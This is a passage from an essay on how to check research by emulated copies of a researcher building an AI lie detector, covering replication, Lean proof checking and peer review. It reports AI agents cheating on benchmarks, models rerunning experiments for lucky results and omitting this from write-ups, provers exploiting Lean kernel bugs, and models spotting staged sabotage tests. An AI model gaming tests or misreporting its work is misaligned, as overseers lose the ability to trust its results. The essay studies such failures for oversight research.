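The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August, kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' best methods reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmark, to most of the simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team excluded 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent, for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 again confirmed the cases. That percentage includes only the cheating that the team's monitoring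 caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to evade detection. Methods developed against a single visible benchmark didn't generalise well, so the team used three to five for each of the ten problems.

For claim 5, the largest model in a family could be hidden from the copies. They would develop the detector on the smaller models and register a prediction for the largest, and somebody else would then test the prediction. This is probably the best evidence available before the next model exists, but it is weaker than a test on that model, which may deceive people in ways that smaller ones never did.

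### Repeating the work from the description alone

Claim 2 is that the code does what the text describes. An outside programmer can test this by writing a new program from the paper, without seeing the original code. If the two programs produce different figures from the same answers, either the original code departs from the text or the text leaves out something important. The programmer can also run the original code on a few cases small enough to score by hand. Rerunning the code on the same answers can't settle the question, because its output doesn't depend on the text.

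Repeating an analysis can be difficult even with the original files. According to Brodeur and colleagues, teams could fully reproduce 58.2 percent of the psychology articles from the final dataset, but only 28.4 percent from the raw data. Part of the difference arose because the raw data were fully available for less than half of the articles. The teams also found coding errors in 43.3 percent of the articles. About six in ten of the articles with coding or reporting problems had only minor ones.

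When the files came with a clear guide, teams could fully reproduce 87.5 percent of articles from the final data, compared with about half when the guide was unclear or missing. The groups were small, and the difference may simply reflect that careful researchers write clearer guides. But an emulated researcher could easily write up every step, and a project could require it.

AI can now do such reruns in bulk. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on the data and code for 4,452 published economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Some discrepancies may be trivial, and somebody still has to check which ones matter, but the figure suggests that many go unnoticed when nobody reruns the calculations.

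A rerun that follows Bob's description faithfully will reproduce his blind spots, including those in how he collected lies. Agreement between two programs is not conclusive either, because programmers working separately can take the same faulty shortcut, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

Some mistakes are also too small for an experiment to detect. Even if the detector remembered all forty test answers that had leaked into its training data, it classified 1,860 of the other 1,960 correctly, or 94.9 percent. A rerun with 2,000 new answers couldn't distinguish this from 95 percent, so the copy that spotted the wrong file name was a better check here.

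### Reading and reporting the result

Even when the measurements are sound, researchers can analyze them in different ways. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, from the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes how different analysts often get different numbers from the same data. A paper may also present a weak result as a strong one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, asked models to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent technique that human researchers had invented and the models had never seen.

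GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times the part of the gain from legitimate changes was only 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training several times, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described at length new mechanisms that did very little. Epoch's staff discovered all this by checking the claims against the experiments.

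Trust in Bob is some protection here, because an honest person doesn't knowingly look for lucky results. But his copies could produce much the same outcome without any of them doing anything wrong. Suppose 150 copies each test a different version of the detector, and all the versions are equally good. On average, the best score will be about 2.6 standard errors above the true one. That is only 1.3 percentage points on Bob's test of 2,000 answers, but about 13 points on a test of 100 questions where the versions are right half the time. If the copies write up only the best-scoring version, readers will see an improvement that doesn't exist.

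Chen and colleagues note this bias in their own comparison. Their agents' best methods outscored ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but each agent result was the best of roughly 150, and the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The remedy is to record every attempt and test the winner once on data that nobody has used.

Human science gives a rough idea of how often published claims fail when other people test them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers in 54 journals. Most attempts had an excellent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and reviewers approved the plans in advance. Only 151 findings (55 percent) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Counted by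 paper, the rate was 49 percent. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

These papers had all been through peer review, so publication in a good journal evidently doesn't guarantee that a positive finding will replicate. I wouldn't apply the figure of one half to alignment research, where tests can be much larger and researchers can often rerun them exactly. Even in the social sciences, the figure depends on how one defines success. The project tried thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and found that an original study and a single replication, at typical sample sizes, often don't contain enough information for a firm conclusion. This problem should be less serious for Bob's copies,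 because testing the detector on another 10,000 answers would be far easier than recruiting another 10,000 volunteers.

### When a prediction fails

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it also requires assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the conditions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

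In Anthropic's April study, Wen and colleagues took one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method may work only on the small models and the dataset for which the agents developed it. The researchers suspected instead that the problem was how they had elicited Sonnet 4's preferences between two replies, which the method relies on. They had tried only one simple way of doing this and didn't test a better one, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

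How much a failure should change someone's mind depends on how much that person trusts the test. Let h be the probability that a claim is true, and a the probability that everything else in the test is in order. Suppose that these are independent, and that the prediction comes true only if both hold. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

h(1 − a) / (1 − ha).

Two readers might both start out 80 percent confident in claim 4, with one 90 percent sure that the control experiment was sound and the other only 60 percent sure. After the experiment fails, the first reader's confidence in the claim drops to 29 percent and the second's to 62 percent. Bob's copies may well be like the second reader. They think the normal way to get a lie is to ask for one, so an outsider's unprompted lies will look to them like strange and unreliable data. If the copies also decide what the failure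 means, they will keep the blind spot that the experiment should have exposed.

A good design reduces the room for this. The control experiment includes lies that the model told on instruction, which the detector should be good at catching. If it flags 95 percent of these and only 5 percent of the other lies in the same run, broken equipment probably doesn't explain the misses. The copies can still object that the other lies weren't lies, but they can register in advance what evidence would convince them, and somebody can test separately whether the statements were lies.

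Replications of human studies have the same problem. The replication project gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the stimulus the original claim was about. Calling the new study a replication assumes that it kept those features, and when the results differ, people reasonably argue about whether it did. A failed replication therefore doesn't prove the original finding false.

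### Failures that tests don't reach

Researchers usually can't measure the property they care about directly, so they measure something else as a proxy. In the April study, a small model stands in for human supervisors and a larger one for an AI more capable than those supervisors. In the August study, benchmark scores stand in for how a model will behave in use, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A method can improve the proxy without changing the property itself, and this possibility arises more often when an overall safety assessment relies on more proxies. Adding benchmarks from different sources helps only if they don't all miss the same thing.

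Testing can miss rare failures even when the measure is perfect. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million conversations. Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that answers a hundred million questions a day would fail almost 30,000 times daily.

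Testers can look for failures where they are most likely instead of sampling ordinary conversations, but somebody has to guess where that is, and Bob's copies would all make similar guesses. Chen and colleagues suggest research on estimating very small probabilities and forecasting new failures from those of earlier models. They also warn that some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, whereas their own agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train and could be tested quickly.

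Other failures are too dangerous to provoke. The detector would matter most for a model that lies to hide an attempt at sabotage, and nobody should let a model carry out real sabotage to test the detector. A tester can stage a harmless version, but a capable model may recognise that it is staged, and then the experiment measures how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested. For such cases, claim 5 may have to rest on indirect evidence even after the larger model exists.

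### Compute, money and waiting time

The cost of an experiment varies widely with the size of the model. OpenRSI, a benchmark of AI research agents, lists as its main examples training projects that need 5,815 to 20,864 H100 GPU-hours per run. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, each run would cost roughly $17,000 to $63,000.

| Experiment | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| One training method in Chen and colleagues' study | About half an hour on one GPU |
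| One model's attempt in Owen and Bye's account | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Nine agents for five days in Wen and colleagues' study | About $18,000 |
| One run of a large training project listed by OpenRSI | 5,815 to 20,864 GPU-hours |

Tests of claims 1, 2 and 4 should be relatively cheap, since the detector is a small program and the model already exists. Most of the money would go to people. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, whereas an agent cost about $4 an hour. At the human rate, an outsider who spends forty hours designing the control for claim 4 would cost $6,000, probably much more than the computing. Running more copies of Bob wouldn't reduce this cost, because someone else has to design the control.

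The wait may be the larger drawback. The New York Times (2026) reports that the social science replication project began in 2019, eventually involved 865 researchers, and produced its results seven years later. Computer experiments are far quicker, but copies that produce a paper every hour could still wait weeks for one outsider to design a test. Claim 5 can't be tested until the next model, so a developer who wants to rely on the detector during that model's training will have to decide before the result is in.

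## Machine-checked proofs

Checking Claim 3, the theorem about the detector's error rate, requires no new model or data. If someone writes out the argument in enough detail, a computer can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Suppose Bob's theorem assumes that the copies finished the detector without using any of the 2,000 test answers, and that the test answers and the answers the detector will meet in use are all independent draws from the same source. Under these assumptions, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the error rate in use exceeds the error rate on the test by more than √(ln 20 / 4,000), or 2.7 percentage points. The detector got 5 percent of the test answers wrong, so the copies conclude that it will get at most 7.7 percent wrong in use. The reasoning is a correct application of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.

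### From a sentence to a verdict

Much recent work on machine-checked proofs uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics as well as software. To check Bob's theorem in Lean, somebody first has to translate it into a formal statement, a claim written in a logical language so that a computer can check a proof of it. Bob can write "the same source" in English without defining it, but the translator has to represent the source as a probability distribution, the detector as a function from answers to yes or no, and independence as a condition on the draws.

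Next, a person or an AI model writes a proof. They can use any method to find it, including as much automated search as they like. Lean expands what they write into a fully explicit proof and passes that to the proof kernel, a small program that checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic, then accepts or rejects the whole proof.

If the kernel accepts a proof and works correctly, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. An axiom is something the proof assumes, so a careless or dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a result depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation. The guide treats the meaning of the statement as a separate question, which the kernel's check doesn't settle.

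The guide also advises users to treat unreviewed proofs by AI models as possible attempts to mislead. Developers train such models by rewarding them for proofs that pass, which also rewards any trick that gets a bad proof through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a file finish without an error even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. The paper traces at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

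Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool that deals with most of these tricks. One party writes the statement in a file that only they control, and the other supplies a proof. The tool builds the proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, confirms that it proves the same statement with the same definitions, rejects any axiom not on an agreed list, and runs the kernel again.

Machine checking is especially useful for the emulation plan because the verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If Bob habitually forgets to check the case where a sample is empty, every copy of him will approve a proof with that gap, but the kernel will reject it. So this check catches blind spots in deductive reasoning as well as slips, as long as the error is in the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion.

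### How a formal statement goes wrong

Errors in the statement itself are harder to catch. Suppose the copies want to prove that the detector never raises more false alarms than it catches lies. They write that the number of lies caught, minus the number of false alarms, is at least zero:

```lean
theorem net_gain (caught falseAlarms : Nat) :
    0 ≤ caught - falseAlarms := Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts this proof, and would accept it for any detector. `Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. A detector that catches 95 lies and raises 4,995 false alarms should have a net gain of −4,900, but here its net gain is 0. If `Nat` were replaced with `Int`, which includes negative whole numbers, the statement would no longer be true automatically, and it would be false.

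Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a real example from FormalMath, a collection of problems for testing AI provers. One problem compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second contains all of these and 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, the subtraction gives 0 and the formula gives 5. The second set therefore no longer contains 1 or 2. The first set now contains all of the second and also 2, so the statement the prover is supposed to prove is false.

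A theorem whose assumptions can't all hold is true whatever its conclusion, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. An early version of a problem in another collection, CombiBench, concerned a repeating word and its shortest period. The translator wrote that no smaller number was a period, but forgot to exclude zero. Every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word could satisfy the assumption, and a prover could prove the theorem without doing any of the mathematics in the original problem.

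A statement can also be weaker than its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that an AI system called Aristotle, working on its own, resolved number 124 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open problems by proving a weaker version than the one he had in mind. Nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof.

Translation errors that make the theorem easier to prove are more dangerous than those that make it false. The copies tend to notice a false theorem because they try to prove it and fail, but they succeed in proving an easier one and so have no reason to recheck the translation.

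### The audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of Lean problems that developers use to score AI provers. They wrote programs that scan each statement for risky patterns, such as subtraction of natural numbers, or division where the divisor might be zero (Lean defines 2/0 as 0). When a program finds such a pattern, it tries to prove that the risky case can't arise, and reports a finding only if that attempt fails. Other programs look for a concrete counterexample to the theorem, contradictory assumptions, or unsound axioms.

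The audit produced 4,833 findings. For about 400 of them, the programs also produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample. The paper's abstract and results table give the number as 398, but a passage in the text gives 399. One collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of these, and those 208 seem to come mostly from statements declared as axioms.

The audit of 10,318 statements does not show that 47 percent of them are wrong. The statements come from 13 released versions of the five collections, including seven versions of miniF2F, so the same defect can appear many times. Several programs can also flag the same statement. Many findings are only warnings, and a language model that reviewed 427 of those from ProverBench dismissed 150 as harmless. But the programs can't detect when a statement leaves out a condition from the original problem, so a statement with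 no findings may still be wrong.

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu illustrate in *ProofGate* the difference between checking a proof and checking that its formal statement matches the original problem. They ran a kernel-level check on 635 published proofs from two AI provers, and all passed, although eleven relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. They then used an automated score to compare formal statements with the original problems. On one set of problems, it rated 15.2 percent as misaligned. The score is rough, but this result was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that experts had found in a separate study.

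All this evidence comes from competition and textbook mathematics, where the original problem is usually clear. Statements about deception or oversight are probably harder to translate.

### Testing the statement

Researchers have several ways to test a formal statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combined three of them while translating a large reference work on mathematical functions into Lean.

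A vacuity check looks for theorems that hold only because their assumptions can't all be true at once. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions most likely contradict each other. However, the check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't rely on. For Bob's theorem, it would be safer to require a machine-checked example that satisfies every assumption at once.

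Another check is to translate the statement back into plain language. One AI model translates the Lean code into English, with the comments removed so that it can't simply repeat what the author meant to write. A second model, the judge, compares the English with the original. A good translation of the `net_gain` theorem would mention that the subtraction stops at zero. But back-translation can fail too. In one statement about the zeros of certain functions, two assumptions contradicted each other, and the judge still called the translation faithful because each assumption looked right separately. The contradiction was found only when someone reviewed the proof, and this case led Mei and Douglas to add the vacuity check.

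The third test is numerical. A program picks values that satisfy the assumptions and calculates both sides of an equation to see whether they match. This test works well for formulas but can miss an error that affects only a few isolated values.

Mei and Douglas tested the combination on three sets of statements with known labels. From their counts we can calculate each method's miss rate.

| Set of statements | Miss rate, combined checks | Miss rate, GPT-5.5 alone | False alarms, combined checks | False alarms, GPT-5.5 alone |
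| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special functions | 1.7% | 9.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate mathematics | 2.8% | 9.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 6.9% | 12.7% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks missed far fewer errors, but they also flagged many more statements labeled correct in the dataset, which someone then had to examine. Experts who reviewed the flags found 61 real defects among the graduate-level statements with this label.

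These tests have a limitation for an emulated researcher, though, because they only compare the formal statement with the informal one or look for faults in the formal statement by itself. If Bob's informal statement contains a bad assumption, a faithful translation will contain it too and will pass every test.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

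The Collatz proof was worthless because it exploited bugs in both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel did not check part of an unusual kind of definition, so anyone who exploited the gap could prove any statement. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built so that nanoda wrongly accepted the expression the kernel had skipped. Another user, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the proof to its essentials and reported the kernel bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week earlier, but the proof had passed a slightly older version.

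De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since defeating it took two separate bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. I think that is right, but two checkers with unrelated bugs give less protection against a deliberate search than against honest mistakes, because someone searching for a proof that passes can look for a weakness in each checker and exploit both in the same file.

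A second checker's origin also matters. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel in July because its author had carried over that part of the official design. A copy of an emulated researcher could repeat the original's mistakes in the same way. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two more kernel bugs that the developers fixed in August. Nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited one of them but accepted a bogus proof based on the other. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have that second bug, so it was apparently the better checker in August.

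*Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that introduced that checker, suggests that bugs like these tend to lie in places the developer never tested, because the developer never thought of the error. That is very close to a blind spot, and a reason to have checkers written by different people. The Lean Kernel Arena now compares 36 checkers, using a test suite that can only contain tricks somebody has thought of. In late November 2026, the official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the suite, but nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one.

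Kernel bugs are probably a small worry for Bob's copies. Exploiting the July bug required bypassing Lean's normal checks and sending a malformed definition straight to the kernel, which an honest mathematician is very unlikely to do by accident. The worry grows if the copies have another AI model write the proofs, because our trust in Bob's motives doesn't extend to that model. In that case, it is worth running several up-to-date checkers with separate origins, since the extra computation is small. The official kernel takes about half an hour of computing time to check Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest checker in the arena takes about a minute.

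### A perfect proof of Bob's theorem

At least two of the assumptions are false, so the 7.7 percent limit may be badly wrong even if the copies' proof passes every checker, the assumptions are consistent, and the formal statement matches Bob's English exactly.

The theorem holds only if the copies built the detector without using the test answers. The mistake with the wrong file broke that condition for forty answers, though this barely changed the error rate. That condition also fails if the copies try 150 versions of the detector on the test and keep the best. A correct theorem for that case has to cover all 150 versions at once, which widens the margin from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

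The other false assumption is much more serious. The theorem assumes that the test answers and the answers in use come from the same source, but the copies got all their lies by telling a model to lie. A detector that has learned to recognise that instruction could be wrong about half the time if half the answers in use were unprompted lies. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to those answers.

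Formal proof makes the assumption explicit but can't correct it. In Lean, "the same source" has to appear as a condition that anyone can find and question. Each condition then needs its own evidence. Project records can show whether the copies used the test answers, and an experiment with unprompted lies can show whether the sources differ in a way that matters.

Bob's copies would probably write the condition down and see nothing wrong with it, so someone else should write the statement, or at least vet it. Suppose an outsider starts from the error rate on answers in use, which is what a user wants to know, and gives the test answers and the answers in use two different distributions. The copies can't prove a limit of 7.7 percent from this. With this approach, the best limit they can prove is 7.7 percent plus d, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions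 give to any event. Somebody then has to find out how large d is, because if nobody knows, it could be anything up to 100 percentage points and the theorem gives no useful limit.

Comparator suits this division of labour because the outsider can control the file with the statement while the copies supply the proof. But the outsider must also supply the important definitions. The tool's documentation warns about challenges that leave a definition for the prover to fill in. A prover asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the two are equivalent. Similarly, copies allowed to define "deceptive" could define it as "given after an instruction to lie" and prove something true about a property that nobody needed to detect.

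Reviewing Bob's finished statement takes less work than writing a new one, but it is likely to catch fewer errors, since a reader who starts from Bob's wording may well adopt his picture of the problem. For each assumption, the reviewer should at least name a real model and a real situation to which it applies.

Claim 2, about the code, needs the same care. The copies could prove that the scoring program returns the exact share of answers the detector gets wrong. That proof would still be valid if the program loaded the wrong file, unless the specification also required that no test answer appear in the training data.

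### Proofs about alignment methods

One of the best examples of a machine-checked result in alignment theory concerns debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more, while the judge settles only a few small questions. Irving also wrote a Lean proof that the main version of the protocol works.

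The Lean proof rules out a mistake in the mathematics. It models human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers each small question with some fixed probability. It assumes that the task breaks down into such questions and that small changes in the answers have only a limited effect on the final result. The proof doesn't show that people behave like the oracle, that important questions break down in this way, or that training would produce a debater who follows the honest strategy.

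Using copies of Bob as the judge creates a further problem. The theorem defines the right answer as the one that the oracle's judgements lead to. If the oracle is Bob, debate may be an efficient way to find out what Bob would conclude after a very long time, and that conclusion would still reflect his blind spots.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, proves lower limits on the accuracy of tiny trained networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. The team based the proofs on their understanding of how the networks work. Trying every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. A shorter proof avoids most of that work but usually gives a looser limit. The team tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starting points, and found that a better understanding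 of the network led to tighter limits.

In these computer-assisted proofs, a mathematical argument shows that a program's method is sound, and the program calculates the limit from the network's weights. This is a weaker check than having a kernel verify the whole proof. But the result is about a real network, so unlike Bob's theorem, it doesn't depend on an assumption that the network resembles some idealised model.

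There are two large obstacles to doing the same for a lie detector. The first is that small errors in the explanation of a network add up, which the team found to be a serious problem even in their toy models. The second is that nobody has a formal definition of deception, whereas "the largest number" is easy to define formally. I therefore expect machine-checked proofs to support particular steps in alignment arguments for some time before they support a claim that a large model is honest.

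### The cost of a proof

Until recently, formal proof took too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert, a proved-correct compiler for the C programming language, at about three person-years of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

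AI models have changed this very quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines. SiliconANGLE reports that a first attempt failed, and that the agents generated 6 billion tokens (pieces of text) while working on the proof. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000. Bob's theorem, which is a short step from a standard result, would cost almost nothing by comparison.

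Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a program verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is an average of almost 1.5 million lines per library, about seven times the length of the seL4 proof.

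The newer project proved much weaker properties than the seL4 team, who proved that their code does what a detailed specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the newer proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the 123 libraries. Each proof shows that a program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could pass even if it decompressed every file into the wrong text. The results are still valuable, because attackers often use such crashes to get into a system and the project found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a similar proof about the detector's code would show only that it doesn't crash.

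Much of the remaining human work is writing the statements to be proved. Mei and Douglas translated about 1,000 entries of their reference work in two person-months, or roughly 20 minutes per entry at ordinary working hours. Those entries were already precise formulas, whereas an outsider who has to work out what Bob's theorem should assume about real models might need days. Faster provers won't shorten that work.

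## Review by living people of different backgrounds

A proof kernel can't judge whether Bob has defined deception sensibly, and an experiment exposes the fault in claim 4 only if somebody thinks of the right control. Both jobs need a person who doesn't share Bob's habits. Science already involves such people through peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and write down what they think is wrong with it.

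Reviewers miss more than most people assume, but journals and conferences often choose them in a hurry. A project that relied on an emulated researcher could do better, starting with a more careful choice of reviewers.

### Who should read the paper

Bob's copies shouldn't pick the reviewers. They would name people whose judgement Bob respects, who often work the way he does. His students learned from him to collect lies by asking for them. His co-authors have used the method in published papers, and his admirers probably admire him partly because his approach already seemed right to them. Any of them may be willing to criticise Bob and still see nothing odd in the method.

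Suppose, for illustration, that half the researchers in the field can recognize the problem with the instruction to lie, but only a tenth of Bob's former students can, and that anyone who can recognize it does so 60 percent of the time. Three reviewers picked at random from the field would have a 66 percent chance of catching it between them, compared with 17 percent for three former students picked the same way.

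A difference between two people helps only if it bears on the error. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same errors at two different universities, so a reviewer from another institution who took the same courses isn't much of an outsider. Differences in training and methods matter more than a difference in institution. Psychologists who study lying in people have long argued about whether lies told on an experimenter's instructions resemble lies that people choose to tell. One of them would probably question Bob's data almost at once, but might be no help with claim 3.

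Reviewers' theoretical commitments also affect how they judge claims about what a result means. A researcher who doubts that language models have any single internal state corresponding to deception will read claim 4 more suspiciously than one who has spent five years looking for that state. A stake in the result also affects how hard reviewers look for faults. Someone with a rival detector has a reason to find real faults in Bob's and to exaggerate small ones, while a developer who needs a working detector next month has a reason to find none. The rival is the better choice, because other people can check whether an objection is exaggerated only if someone raises it.

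General reviewing skill is harder to select for. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology get better ratings from editors. But *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted the quality of 2,856 rated reviews. Editors' ratings are also a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer finds.

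The living Bob should read some of the papers as well. He is the person most likely to notice when a copy argues for something he never would, so he can catch errors that come from a bad imitation. He has also kept learning since the project made the copies, and may know of criticisms that they don't. But he would have collected the lies in the same way. If Bob rejects a paper that his copies approved, something has probably gone wrong, but his approval mostly confirms that the imitation is good, so he shouldn't take an outsider's place.

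### How many errors reviewers find

An experimenter can measure how often reviewers miss errors by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger version with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training two of the three groups of reviewers between papers made little difference.

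These figures imply miss rates of 67 to 75 percent. If each reviewer independently had a 71 percent chance of missing any given error, three reviewers would all miss 36 percent of errors, and ten would all miss 3 percent. The real figures are bound to be higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Schroter and colleagues found that biased assignment of patients to treatments was the easiest error to catch, and that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors involving a study's context.

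However, the counts understate what reviewers notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors described listing three fatal flaws, telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller list. A tally of planted errors would presumably record five misses. Journals mainly want a verdict, and a reviewer can stop once the verdict is clear. A project that wants to know everything wrong with Bob's paper should ask reviewers for a full list and pay them for their time.

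A more serious limitation is the kind of error used in these experiments. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur distinguishes study errors, which statistical analysis can detect, from mental model errors, which lie in researchers' background beliefs. Schroter and colleagues planted errors of method, but Bob's belief that the normal way to get a lie is to ask for one is a mental model error. A psychologist might catch it far more often than 30 percent of the time, while a group of lie detector specialists might never catch it.

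### Hiding the name

People would copy Bob only because they trust him, so his name would strongly influence reviewers. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's name affects reviews. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

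A famous name might also affect who agrees to review, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. If they saw a name, it was only after they opened the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

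Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had the same data and conclusions. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which people extend a good impression from what they know to what they don't.

Reviewers can reasonably give some weight to Bob's track record, since a Nobel laureate's papers are probably better than average. But doing so makes their review a much weaker outside check, because anyone who relies on Bob's copies has already counted that record in the copies' favour. If the reviewers count it again, their approval adds much less than it seems to.

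Hiding the author's name should make verdicts fairer, but it may not help reviewers find more errors. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names commented on an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they had to sign their reports and 2.1 if they didn't. Reviewers who knew the names commented on 1.8 and 1.9, respectively. However, an older trial of 127 manuscripts, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), found that reviews were slightly better with the names removed, scoring 3.5 rather than 3.1 on a five-point scale.

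In the 1990 trial, hiding the authors' identities worked for only 73 percent of reviewers. Hiding them would be even harder if copies of Bob wrote half the papers on lie detectors. Mixing in papers by other people would help somewhat.

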